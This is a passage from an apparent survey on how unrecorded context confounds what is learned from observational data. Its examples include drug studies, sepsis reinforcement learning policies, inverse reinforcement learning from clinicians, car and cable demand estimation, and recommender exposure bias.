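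HIV destroys white blood cells called CD4 cells, and doctors tended to start the drug when a man's CD4 count fell. Adjusting for each man's condition when follow-up began, including his CD4 count, lowered the ratio to 2.3. The drug still looked harmful because doctors often decided whether to start it months or years later, based on newer counts.

Adjusting for the latest counts as well gives a ratio of 0.4. Hernán and colleagues explain that this ratio has no causal meaning, although it makes zidovudine look very effective. Earlier treatment affects later counts, so holding the counts fixed removes any benefit that the drug brings by raising them. The adjustment can also create a false benefit. Zidovudine can cause anaemia, and so can failing bone marrow, which nobody measured. If two men have equally low red blood cell counts and only one takes zidovudine, the drug may explain the treated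 man's count, while the untreated man is more likely to have failing marrow. The treated man then looks healthier for a reason unrelated to the drug's effect on survival.

A marginal structural model avoids both problems by using the counts to weight the men instead of holding the counts fixed. Suppose that 100 men have low counts and 100 have high ones, and that doctors treat 80 of the men with low counts and 20 of the men with high counts. Each man gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the treatment he received. The 80 treated men with low counts each have a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, so together they represent 100 men. The 20 untreated men with low counts each have a weight of 5, so they also represent 100. The same happens among the men with high counts. In the weighted population, half the men at each level get the drug, as if by coin toss, so the analyst can compare the death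 rates of treated and untreated men directly.

When treatment can start in any month, the analyst multiplies the monthly probabilities together:

weight = 1 / Π P(treatment in month *k* | earlier treatment, counts and symptoms so far)

After two years, the probability of a man's own treatment history ranged from 0.002 to 0.939, so some men counted as 500 men and others as 1.06. To keep a few unusual histories from dominating the result, Hernán and colleagues replaced the 1 in the formula with the probability of the same history given only earlier treatment and the man's condition at the start. The weights then ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. With similar weights to account for men who dropped out, the death-rate ratio was 0.7 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0).

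This adjustment needed a dated record of every factor that influenced both the decision to treat and the risk of death, along with a correct model of how doctors decided. Hernán and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from the data whether the record is complete, and that in practice it never quite is. It probably helped that doctors based many of the decisions on a laboratory result and that the men gave blood every six months. The method also fails if every patient of some kind gets the same treatment, because then there are no similar patients with a different treatment to give extra weight to.

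### Spironolactone: severity that the prescriber saw

Spironolactone provides a stricter test because a large trial had already measured its effect. *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality* (1999) reports this trial, RALES, which randomly assigned 1,663 patients with severe heart failure to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of two years, 35% of patients on spironolactone died, compared with 46% on placebo (relative risk 0.70).

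Freemantle, Marston and colleagues (2013), in *Making inferences on treatment effects from real world data*, tried to reproduce this result from British general-practice records. They selected patients on high doses of diuretics and excluded those with kidney problems, recent cancer and several other conditions. They then gave each remaining patient a propensity score, which is the probability of getting the drug given recorded details such as age, other illnesses and other prescriptions. Treated patients were matched with untreated ones who had almost the same score, and the matched analysis included 4,412 patients.

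In the matched groups, spironolactone appeared to increase the risk of death substantially. The estimate was 6.4 standard errors from that of the RALES trial, too large a gap to be chance. Yet the treated patients survived about as well as those in the trial, with just over 80% alive after a year, so the problem was probably in the comparison group. Freemantle and colleagues suggest that prescribers used information about the severity of the heart failure that the score did not capture, so the matching paired treated patients with people who were less ill.

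The pattern of errors supports this explanation. If the matching had worked, the drug's estimated effect should have been similar whatever the patient's score. Instead the estimates varied, and the most misleading came from patients with below-average scores. Their records did not make them look like candidates for spironolactone, so a doctor who prescribed it to them had probably noticed something else.

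Matching patients more closely on the same variables could not adjust for anything else the prescriber noticed. Freemantle and colleagues recommend that analysts reproduce a known trial result before using the same records to answer a new question. They cite a statin study by Smeeth and colleagues, which used 39 variables in its propensity scores and agreed with the trials on heart attacks and strokes. Doctors usually prescribe statins by estimating a patient's long-term risk with a formula, and the formula's inputs are in the patient's record.

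Analysts who know why doctors prescribe a drug can sometimes correct for confounding by changing the analysis. Siltari, Auvinen and Murtola (2021), in *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer*, describe a preliminary finding that Finnish men on diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of other men. The association was strongest in men who had taken low doses for a year or less. Two drugs, furosemide and spironolactone, accounted for most of it, and doctors use both to treat the fluid retention that often comes with terminal cancer. When Siltari and colleagues excluded spironolactone and the group of diuretics that includes furosemide, the ratio fell to 1.25.

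### How often adjusted records agree with trials

Individual examples might be unrepresentative, so *Association is not causation* (Rush, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) compared 94 non-randomised studies of heart-failure drugs with 25 trials. All 94 studies had adjusted for recorded differences between patients. The table counts estimates of each drug's effect on deaths among patients whose hearts pump out an abnormally small share of their blood with each beat.

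| Drug | Trials found | Estimates showing benefit | No clear effect | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE inhibitors and related drugs | Benefit | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Beta-blockers | Benefit | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Spironolactone and related drugs | Benefit | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Statins | No effect | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Digoxin | No effect | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Some of the studies that found no clear effect may have been too small to detect one. Small size cannot explain the 14 estimates in favour of statins, which the trials had found to make no difference. For beta-blockers, the agreement in the table may be partly due to a bias that happened to be in the same direction as the real effect. Rush and colleagues also looked at patients whose hearts pump out a normal share of blood. The trials found no benefit from beta-blockers in those patients, but 9 of 13 estimates from non-randomised studies showed one.

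More recent methods have not solved the problem. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*, wrote down the trial they would have liked to run and applied its rules to British patient records, an approach called target trial emulation. This prevents some errors of design, such as counting the time before a patient starts a drug as time on the drug. They then tried four ways of adjusting for differences between patients who started a drug and those who did not. The table gives the estimated ratio of deaths over two years, with numbers below 1 favouring the drug.

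| Source of the estimate | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trial | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 | 2.05 |
| Matching on propensity scores | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Weighting | 1.18 | 2.30 |
| Combined models of treatment and outcome | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| Transformer reading the whole patient history | 1.16 | 1.44 |

The methods estimate slightly different quantities, so small differences between their results mean little. But none showed the benefit of beta-blockers, and all made digoxin look harmful. Weighting left both estimates further from the trial results than making no adjustment did.

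Fan and colleagues also ran a simulation with real patients' characteristics but made-up treatment decisions and deaths, in which the true ratio was 0.61. With all five confounders, the methods gave estimates between 0.61 and 0.66. When two were left out, weighting gave 0.78 and the combined models gave 0.75. The Transformer, a type of neural network also used in language models, stayed at 0.64 because its input included the patient's history, which still contained information about the two omitted illnesses. Its failure on the real decisions suggests that the history did not contain what the doctors had acted on. For example, a standard grading of how badly heart failure limits a patient's daily life was missing for over 95% of patients.

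These comparisons are difficult because patients who start a drug may differ in many ways from patients who start nothing. Comparing two drugs that doctors use for the same purpose tends to be more reliable. Even so, Fan and colleagues cite one project whose emulations agreed with 6 of 10 trials, and another that compared only drugs of this kind with each other and agreed with 56% of 32 trials.

### Asthma: a true pattern and a dangerous rule

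The pneumonia records studied in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lacked information about the care patients received. A 1990s project had used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One program produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk.

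Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that asthmatics probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The prediction was therefore accurate for asthmatics who got this care, but a hospital that used it to send them home would have withheld the treatment that made it accurate.

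The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers chose a simpler model for patients because, although they could have corrected the networks for asthma, they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women may also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that shows each variable's contribution as a graph. It also associated asthma with lower risk, as well as chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect the last two associations have a similar explanation.

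With such a model, a doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. But deleting it treats asthmatics as average, when their risk without hospital care is much higher, and other variables such as wheezing may still make their predicted risk too low. Redrawing it requires a figure from outside the data for how much asthma raises the risk. To estimate that figure, the analyst would need a record of the care each patient received and enough asthmatics who had gone without intensive care. If hospitals had admitted nearly all asthmatics to intensive care, no statistical method could estimate it from their records.

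### Learning a treatment policy for sepsis

The same gap affects systems that learn which treatment to recommend. Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to use. Reinforcement learning seems well suited to the problem because each decision affects the patient's later condition, and the outcome that matters most may come days later.

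Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained a treatment policy on the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients. They divided each stay into four-hour periods, described the patient in each period by 48 numbers, and sorted the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not, with smaller adjustments for signs of recovery or decline during the stay. A neural network learned to estimate the total future reward of each action, and the policy chose the action with the highest estimate. Raghu and colleagues advised against relying on the policy for the sickest patients, for whom they had little data, and noted that factors missing from the 48 numbers could act as confounders.

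In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues found that policies learned from similar records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the records associated aggressive treatment with poor results. The records contained almost no very sick patients who had gone untreated, so the algorithm had little evidence of how badly such patients would do. It rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had a known high death rate.

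Suppose doctors treat all of the 500 sickest patients and half of them die. The estimated survival rate with treatment is 50%. To estimate survival without treatment, the algorithm has to extrapolate, perhaps from mildly ill patients who went untreated, 90% of whom survived. Withholding treatment then looks like the better choice. Weighting cannot correct this because, as Hernán and colleagues explained, there are no untreated patients this sick to receive the extra weight. The problem would remain even if the records captured severity completely.

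Restricting the available actions caused a different error. When the only decision was whether to put a patient on a ventilator, the algorithm recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues added fluids and vasopressors to the list of actions.

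The way an analyst summarises patients also affects the learned policy. In one experiment, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy that treated everyone in a cluster alike. They then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The starting point should not affect how anyone is treated, but the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

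### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

A hospital would want evidence that a learned policy works before using it. The usual method, importance sampling, resembles the weighting in the zidovudine study. Each patient's outcome gets the weight

weight = Π P(the policy takes the doctor's action) / P(doctors take that action),

with one factor for each decision. If the policy always recommends a single action, one disagreement makes the numerator zero and removes the patient from the calculation. A policy that agreed with doctors 70% of the time would match all 13 decisions of an average stay in only about 1% of cases (0.7¹³).

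In the test data of Gottesman and colleagues, doctors had treated an average of 25 out of 3,855 patients exactly as the learned policy recommended. These patients were also unusual in that their stays averaged 3.7 periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always choosing doctors' most common treatment in the same situation matched only 167 patients.

With one version of this method, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to save the most lives. Only patients who had received neither matched this policy, and they had been less ill from the start. The weights should correct for this, but they can do so only if each patient's summary includes whatever led doctors to withhold treatment, and if some very ill patients went without it.

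Raghu and colleagues had also checked the policy more directly, by plotting death rates against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. For moderately ill patients the curve was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where doctor and policy agreed. Gottesman and colleagues got the same shape for two absurd policies, one that never treats anyone and one that picks doses at random, so the shape is not good evidence for the policy. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses that doctors gave. The difference therefore mainly reflected how much treatment the patient had received, and sicker patients had received more.

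### Attempts at repair

Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only actions that doctors have taken often enough to evaluate, and to look for policies close to current practice. These limits would rule out the advice to leave the sickest patients untreated, but researchers would also give up hope of finding a radically better treatment in old records. Gottesman and colleagues also recommend asking clinicians whether the summary of each patient leaves out anything important.

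Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, tried to correct the bias against treatment directly. They traced part of it to clusters that mix patients in septic shock with healthier ones. The healthier patients get less treatment and survive more often, so treatment looks harmful within the cluster. Before forming the clusters, they therefore gave more weight to measurements that correlate with treatments and outcomes. Patients with and without shock then tended to fall into different clusters, and when they shared one, doctors had given them more similar doses. The method also shows a doctor a range of acceptable doses instead of a single recommendation, and marks doses that appear too rarely in the data to judge.

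The new clusters make better use of the recorded data, but they cannot recover information that was never recorded. In this model, doctors' actual decisions scored no better than a policy of giving no vasopressors and as little fluid as possible. Either intensive care for sepsis achieves almost nothing on average, or some of the bias remained. The model also rated 69.9% of doctors' decisions worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence. That confidence level accounts for the limited number of patients, but not for hidden context.

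A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025), published in the medical journal JAMA, used reinforcement learning on a narrower question, when to add vasopressin for patients already on another vasopressor. Under the learned rule, more patients would receive vasopressin than doctors gave it to, and they would receive it earlier. Patients whose treatment was close to what the rule recommended were less likely to die in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences. A single well-defined decision leaves more comparable patients for each option than a choice among 25 actions every four hours, and this rule does not tend to leave people untreated, as earlier ones did. But the doctors who started vasopressin early may have differed from the others, or had different patients, in ways that the records omit. The same kind of adjustment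 gave a wrong answer in the spironolactone study, so the rule needs to be tested in a randomised trial.

### Unusual decisions: mistakes or bedside knowledge

Anyone who uses IRL to infer doctors' priorities has to decide what to make of doctors who depart from common practice. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, treat large departures as mistakes. They used intensive-care records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, sorted the patients' conditions into 200 clusters, and inferred a reward for each cluster from the doctors' behaviour. They then gave each patient's treatment a score:

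score = exp(average of [expected reward of the doctor's action − expected reward of the best action])

A doctor who always took the best action according to the inferred reward would score 1. In their main analysis, Bovenzi and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring half of the patients and inferred the reward again from the rest. They argue that if a patient's treatment includes recognisable mistakes, it probably includes less obvious ones too.

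Benac and colleagues, in the work described earlier, start from the opposite assumption, that doctors had good reasons and the record is incomplete. Both assumptions can fit the same decision. Suppose 100 patients have the same low blood pressure on paper. Doctors give fluids to 80 of them and withhold them from the other 20 because they can hear that those patients already have fluid in their lungs. The noisy-choice formula puts the advantage of fluids at ln(80/20), or 1.39. If pruning removes 15 of the 20 exceptions, the advantage doubles to ln(80/5), or 2.77. The learner becomes more certain that fluids suit everyone because pruning removed most of the evidence against it.

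If the 20 decisions were errors, pruning would improve the inferred reward. Bovenzi and colleagues checked whether the pruned patients had died in hospital more often, and found no association for low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). They note that death is a crude measure of the quality of care. An association would also have been hard to interpret, because more deaths among the pruned patients could mean that they got worse treatment, or that they were sicker in ways that led doctors to try something unusual. Finding no association does not show that the decisions were good, since mistakes with mild cases and sensible exceptions for severe ones could cancel out.

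The same uncertainty affects their findings about fairness. Among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients stood to gain more than White patients from consensus treatment. This could reflect worse care, as other research on racial disparities suggests. But the method measures the gain with the inferred reward, which assumes that the consensus is right for every patient who looks the same in the record. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may not share a clear consensus, and that a poor first estimate of the reward could make the method discard relevant cases.

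### Testing for private information

Economists have ways to test whether hidden context, which they call private information, explains unusual decisions. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk from the information available at the time of the visit, and looked for patients whose treatment did not match the prediction. They then used those patients' outcomes to judge whether the doctors had relevant information that the model lacked.

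Test results show whether the doctor's suspicion was justified. Doctors tested many people whom the model rated low-risk, and the tests rarely led to any benefit. If the doctors had noticed a warning sign that was not in the record, more of these patients should have turned out to need treatment. Untested patients have no results, but their records include what happened later. Many whom the model rated high-risk went on to have serious heart problems or die, which should not have happened if the doctors had been right to judge them safe.

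That evidence does not rule out one good reason for not testing. A doctor may agree that a patient is at high risk but know that the patient is too frail for surgery, which would make a test pointless. Mullainathan and Obermeyer addressed this by comparing shifts, since some teams test more than others and patients do not choose which team is working when they arrive.

In an invented example, one team tests 40% of high-risk patients and another tests 60%, and 10% of these patients die under the first team and 8% under the second. The patients are alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded, so the 20 extra tests per 100 patients saved two lives. If the first team had left out only patients who could not benefit, the extra tests would have saved nobody. The actual comparison of shifts supported the conclusion that doctors were missing high-risk patients who would have benefited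 from a test. Doctors were therefore testing both too many people and too few, which a general reluctance or eagerness to test cannot easily explain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and rely too heavily on obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

Rambachan's test of New York judges also relies on near-random assignment, but his problem is harder in that he cannot observe whether jailed defendants would have missed a court date, whereas hospitals often have a record when an untested patient has a heart attack.

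Both designs detect mistakes in groups of decisions. They can show that doctors test too few high-risk patients, but not which untested patients a doctor was right to leave untested, and pruning requires judging each case. They also assume part of what IRL is meant to infer. The comparison of shifts counts a death as a bad outcome that a test should have prevented, which is reasonable in an emergency department. It would be a poor way to judge the decisions of a doctor whose patient had asked to be kept comfortable and spared further tests, especially if nobody had recorded the request.

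## Purchases, clicks and viewing: field data and randomised exposure

Sales records include only what people bought and what they paid. Unlike most hospital records, they don't include an outcome, such as survival, that nearly everyone cares about, so economists who estimate demand have to infer what buyers value from their choices. Context missing from the records can make buyers appear to like high prices.

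### Buyers who seem to enjoy paying

Suppose a café sells a plain coffee for $3 and a better one for $5, and 60% of customers buy the better one. The records contain the prices but nothing about flavour. Under the noisy-choice model, the log-odds of buying the dearer coffee equal the $2 difference in price times the weight *w* that customers put on a dollar:

ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 2w, so w = +0.20

The learner infers that customers like to pay more. If the better flavour is worth 1.4 on the same scale, the equation becomes 2w + 1.4 = 0.41, and w is −0.50. If the café raises the price of the better coffee to $6, the model without flavour predicts that 65% of customers will buy it, and the model with flavour predicts 48%.

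Flavour is a confounder here because it leads the café to charge more and customers to buy. The seller sets the price using knowledge that is missing from the data, as the doctor on the ward does when choosing a treatment.

Trajtenberg (1989), in *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations*, met this problem when he tried to measure how much each improvement in CT scanners was worth to the hospitals that bought them. He fitted a version of the noisy-choice model that groups similar options together, and some of his estimates gave price a positive weight, as if hospitals preferred more expensive machines. An analyst can't use a positive weight to convert the value of an improvement into dollars, because the conversion compares that value with the harm of paying one dollar more.

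Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, developed what became the standard remedy, using nearly every car model sold in the United States over 20 years. Each model counts once for each year it was on sale, which gives 2,217 observations. The simplest version of their analysis applies the noisy-choice formula to market shares:

ln(share buying car *j* / share buying no new car) = w × price + weighted sum of recorded features + ξ

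The last term, ξ (xi), is the car's hidden quality, which includes style, prestige, reputation and anything else that buyers respond to but the data omit. An ordinary regression treats ξ as unrelated to price. Berry and colleagues used instruments instead, and the estimates changed a great deal.

| | Ordinary regression | With instruments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on price, per $1,000 | −0.089 | −0.216 |
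| Weight on power relative to the car's weight | −0.121 | 1.965 |
| Weight on air conditioning as standard | −0.035 | 1.289 |
| Models with inelastic demand | 1,494 | 22 |

The ordinary regression implied that demand was inelastic for almost any car that cost less than about $11,200, meaning that a 1% rise in price would lose less than 1% of sales. A manufacturer could then earn more by making fewer cars, so no sensible firm would leave its price there. The regression also got the weights on other features wrong, implying that a typical buyer would pay $390 to avoid having air conditioning. The corrected weights make it worth about $6,000, which is probably too high for air conditioning alone because Berry and colleagues included it as a stand-in for luxury.

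Hidden quality was easy to notice in these data. So many people buy cars that chance cannot explain the gaps between predicted and actual sales, and a model without a term for hidden quality almost always fails the usual statistical tests. Sales data also often include pairs of products that both sell, even though one is cheaper and better in every recorded respect. On the ward, by contrast, every candidate reward fitted the overall treatment rate perfectly, so there was no visible sign of a problem.

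To estimate the value of a car's hidden quality, the method relies on the recorded features of other cars as instruments. A car with many close rivals cannot be sold at a large profit margin, so the rivals' features affect its price. These instruments are valid only if a car's hidden quality is unrelated to the recorded features of all the cars on sale. Berry and colleagues call this a strong assumption. A manufacturer that fits a powerful engine may well also take more trouble over hidden qualities such as styling.

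Correcting the weight on price doesn't account for differences between buyers. If a Yugo and a Mercedes have equal market shares, the simple model predicts that a rise in the price of a BMW will send equal numbers of buyers to each. The full version of the method lets buyers vary in how much they care about size, power and other features, so it predicts that most people who give up on a BMW will choose a similar car. It also allows for a quality that everyone except the analyst can see.

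### The part of a price that nothing explains

Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, proposed a simpler two-step correction. The analyst first predicts each product's price from its recorded features and some instruments. A product that costs more than predicted is probably better in some way that nobody recorded, so the analyst then adds the unexplained part of the price to the choice model as a variable that stands in for this hidden quality.

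They tried it on 11,810 American households choosing between an aerial, basic cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. Cable prices varied across 172 local markets, as did programme quality, which was not recorded in the data. They also applied the method of Berry and colleagues to the same households. The table gives the weight on a dollar of monthly cost for the poorest and richest of five income groups.

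| Method | Household income | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrin and Train | Under $25,000 | −0.0202 | −0.1003 |
| Petrin and Train | $100,000 or more | +0.0106 | −0.0692 |
| Berry and colleagues | Under $25,000 | −0.0245 | −0.0922 |
| Berry and colleagues | $100,000 or more | +0.0108 | −0.0569 |

Without correction, three of the five groups seemed to prefer higher prices for television. The poorest group seemed to dislike them, but its estimated weight on price was a fifth of the corrected one, which distorted every value calculated from it. For example, the option to buy pay-per-view programmes seemed to be worth $21 a month to these households before the correction and $6 after it.

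The corrected estimates are much less certain, with a standard error on price about ten times as large. Petrin and Train regard the earlier precision as false because it came from assuming that price was unrelated to hidden quality.

The close agreement between the two methods provides only limited reassurance, because both need instruments. Petrin and Train used the prices that the same cable company charged in other places. These are good instruments if they reflect the company's costs, but not if the company advertises nationally and raises its prices everywhere. When Petrin and Train dropped these prices and relied on the make-up of the local population instead, buyers appeared to dislike high prices even more, as expected if the first correction had removed only part of the bias.

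Hidden context can also make a drawback seem to deter people more than it does. Petrin and Train point out that people who love an activity may choose to live near it. If keen hikers move close to the hills, people who live far away hike less partly because they were never keen on hiking, and a learner will overestimate how much a long drive puts people off.

### Why someone clicked, and why they saw the item

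In a recommender's log, the hidden reasons for a user's choice cause different errors from the hidden reasons for what the platform showed. The user may have been ill, in a bad mood or buying a present, while the platform usually showed what an earlier version of the recommender predicted the user would like.

An invented example shows the first problem. An online chemist has 1,000 customers with identical tastes, and 200 of them have a cold. Half of the people with colds buy cough sweets, and so do 5% of the others, which makes 100 + 40 = 140 sales. A learner that treats purchases as signs of taste infers that these 140 people like cough sweets. The next month, when nobody has a cold, the chemist recommends cough sweets to all 140. Seven buy some, the same 5% as among the other customers, because the earlier purchases mostly reflected who had a cold.

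For the second problem, suppose a film service has 1,000 viewers, 200 of them documentary fans. If the service showed everyone a new documentary on their home page, 80% of the fans and 10% of the others would watch it. The existing recommender is accurate at identifying fans, so it shows the film to 90% of them and 5% of the others.

| Viewers | Shown the film | Watched it | Would watch if shown |
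| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fans (200) | 180 | 144 | 160 (80%) |
| Others (800) | 40 | 4 | 80 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 220 | 148 | 240 (24%) |

Of the 220 people who saw the film on their page, 67% watched it. A learner that takes this as the film's general appeal overestimates it by a factor of almost three. If it instead counts everyone who didn't watch as uninterested, its estimate from the same log is 14.8%, which is too low because most of those people never saw the film on their page. This second error can perpetuate itself. If the next recommender learns that the other viewers don't watch documentaries, it will show them even fewer and collect even less evidence that some of them would enjoy one.

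### Weighting by the chance of exposure

*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applies an idea from medical statistics to the second problem. Showing someone an item resembles giving a patient a drug, so an analyst can reuse the weighting method from the zidovudine study. Each recorded response gets a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, the probability that it would enter the record at all. In the film example, the 144 fans each count as 1/0.9 of a viewer and the 4 others each count as 20:

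144 / 0.9 + 4 / 0.05 = 160 + 80 = 240

The estimate is now 24%, the correct figure. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives the version that developers use to train a model that predicts ratings:

estimated average error = 1 / (users × items) × Σ (error on each observed rating / its propensity)

The sum includes only observed ratings, but on average the estimate equals the error over all user-item pairs.

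The estimate is correct on average but unstable. If five of the other viewers, instead of four, had watched the documentary, the estimate would have risen from 24% to 26%. Real catalogues contain many items that the recommender almost never shows to a given person, and a single click on one of them can carry a very large weight.

The propensities also have to be right. Suppose the analyst doesn't know who the fans are and gives every viewer the overall propensity of 0.22. The weighted estimate is then 148 / 0.22 = 673 viewers, or 67%, the same as without weighting. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes that researchers usually assume they have the right propensities, and that checking them is an open problem outside simple cases, such as the tendency to click on whatever is at the top of a list. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) adds that researchers can check them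 only indirectly, by seeing whether the recommendations improve. Recommendations could also improve for other reasons.

A company can program its recommender to choose items partly at random and record the probability of each choice, whereas nobody knows the probability that a particular doctor would have treated a particular patient. But many recommenders show only the items with the highest predicted scores. Every other item then has a propensity of zero, and weighting can't make up for responses that don't exist. Users also decide for themselves which films to rate, with probabilities that the company doesn't set, and they tend to rate the ones they liked.

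Weighting by exposure does not remove the confounding by indication in the chemist example. Even if every customer had seen the cough sweets with the same known probability, people with colds would still have bought most of them.

### Looking for the hidden cause in the pattern of choices

*The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) tries to reconstruct the hidden cause from the data. It first fits a model of which items each person came across, without using their ratings. If someone has seen dozens of horror films and few comedies, the model summarises this in a few numbers, which serve as a substitute for whatever led that person to those films. A second model then predicts ratings from the films and the substitute.

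This method works best when a hidden cause affects many items. Somebody with a cold may buy cough sweets, tissues and soup in the same week, and the combination reveals the illness. If the cold leads them to buy only cough sweets, no pattern in the purchases reveals it, and the method has to assume that no such cause exists. A one-off present for a nephew poses a similar problem.

The statistician Alexander D'Amour criticised the general approach in a 2019 paper on its failure cases. Different hidden causes can produce the same pattern of exposure but imply different effects, so even unlimited data may not be enough to tell which is right. A richer pattern can help identify the hidden cause. But if a person's viewing history reveals the cause exactly, people with the same value of the cause may have seen the same films, in which case the analyst cannot compare those who saw a film with those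 who did not.

*Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) uses a different technique, front-door adjustment. It requires a recorded step through which the whole effect of a recommendation passes, such as opening a product's page before buying it. The analyst estimates how recommendations affect page openings and how page openings affect purchases, then combines the two estimates. The technique assumes that the hidden cause does not directly influence the middle step. This is implausible when the hidden cause is a cold, which would make someone more likely both to open the page for cough sweets and to buy them. The method gave better recommendations than its competitors on three real datasets, which is useful to a shop but is weak evidence that the method found the true reasons behind people's choices.

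### Items shown at random

The best check on these corrections is to show people some items that nobody selected for them. In the film example, the service could put the documentary on the home pages of 100 randomly chosen viewers. About 24 of them, give or take 8, would watch it, which would rule out the figure of 67%.

Yahoo's music service produced an early dataset of this kind, called R3. It combines ratings of songs that users had chosen to rate with ratings from 5,400 users who each rated ten songs picked at random. The random songs got much lower ratings on average, which is direct evidence that people mostly rate music they expect to like. Researchers can train a model on the ratings of chosen songs and test it on the ratings of random ones.

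Ratings take effort, but most platforms learn from what people do without being asked. *KuaiRand* (2022) is a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 300 million daily users. For two weeks, the app inserted randomly chosen videos into people's normal feeds, millions of times in all, and recorded 12 kinds of response, including clicks, viewing time and whether someone saved the video as a favourite. The app did not tell people it was doing this, so they had no reason to treat the random videos differently from the rest of their feed.

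Random exposure removes the link between the platform's predictions and what people see, so it deals with the second hidden cause but not the first. If the chemist showed cough sweets to a random sample of customers during the cold season, 14% would buy them. This would be an accurate estimate of how many people buy cough sweets when a fifth of them are ill. A dataset like KuaiRand can therefore confirm that a model correctly predicts clicks on videos shown at random, but not why people clicked or whether they were glad they did.

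### Engagement and what people say they want

Some researchers have also asked people directly. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Twitter for the same users. One used the platform's own ranking, which predicted whether a person would reply to a tweet, share it, linger on it or engage with it in some other way. The other listed the newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

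The study took place in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranking, and the researchers used Twitter's API to request the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

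Participants preferred the tweets from Twitter's ranking by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter had found in its own experiments that its ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so a learner that measured success by time spent would have inferred that people preferred the ranking for political tweets too.

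Readers rated the political tweets that the ranking selected as much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. These tweets also contained more attacks on the other political side, and reading them made people feel worse about that side. Across all tweets, political or not, readers reported slightly more happiness as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Both versions drew on the accounts the same person had chosen to follow, which controls for the possibility that people see angry tweets because they follow angry accounts. The control is imperfect, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because over the years the ranking also influences whom people follow. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and people don't normally rate about 20 tweets in a row when they use the site.

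Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, labelled the basic human values that posts expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They then examined which values the ranking amplified and compared them with the values users stated for themselves. They attribute the mismatch to tensions in engagement itself, which would mean that predicting engagement more accurately could not remove it.

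### Chips, salad and the length of a visit

People may engage with things they don't want because they lack self-control. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. If the host refills the bowl, that may make the guest happy, or it may make things worse if the guest would rather have stopped. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been kind.

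Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and counts the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's real ones. The user looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the thoughtful side still has an interest in the next one. There is also a probability *p* that the item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". If a wanted item is worth *v* on average and the time it takes is worth *W*, then

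expected number of items = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

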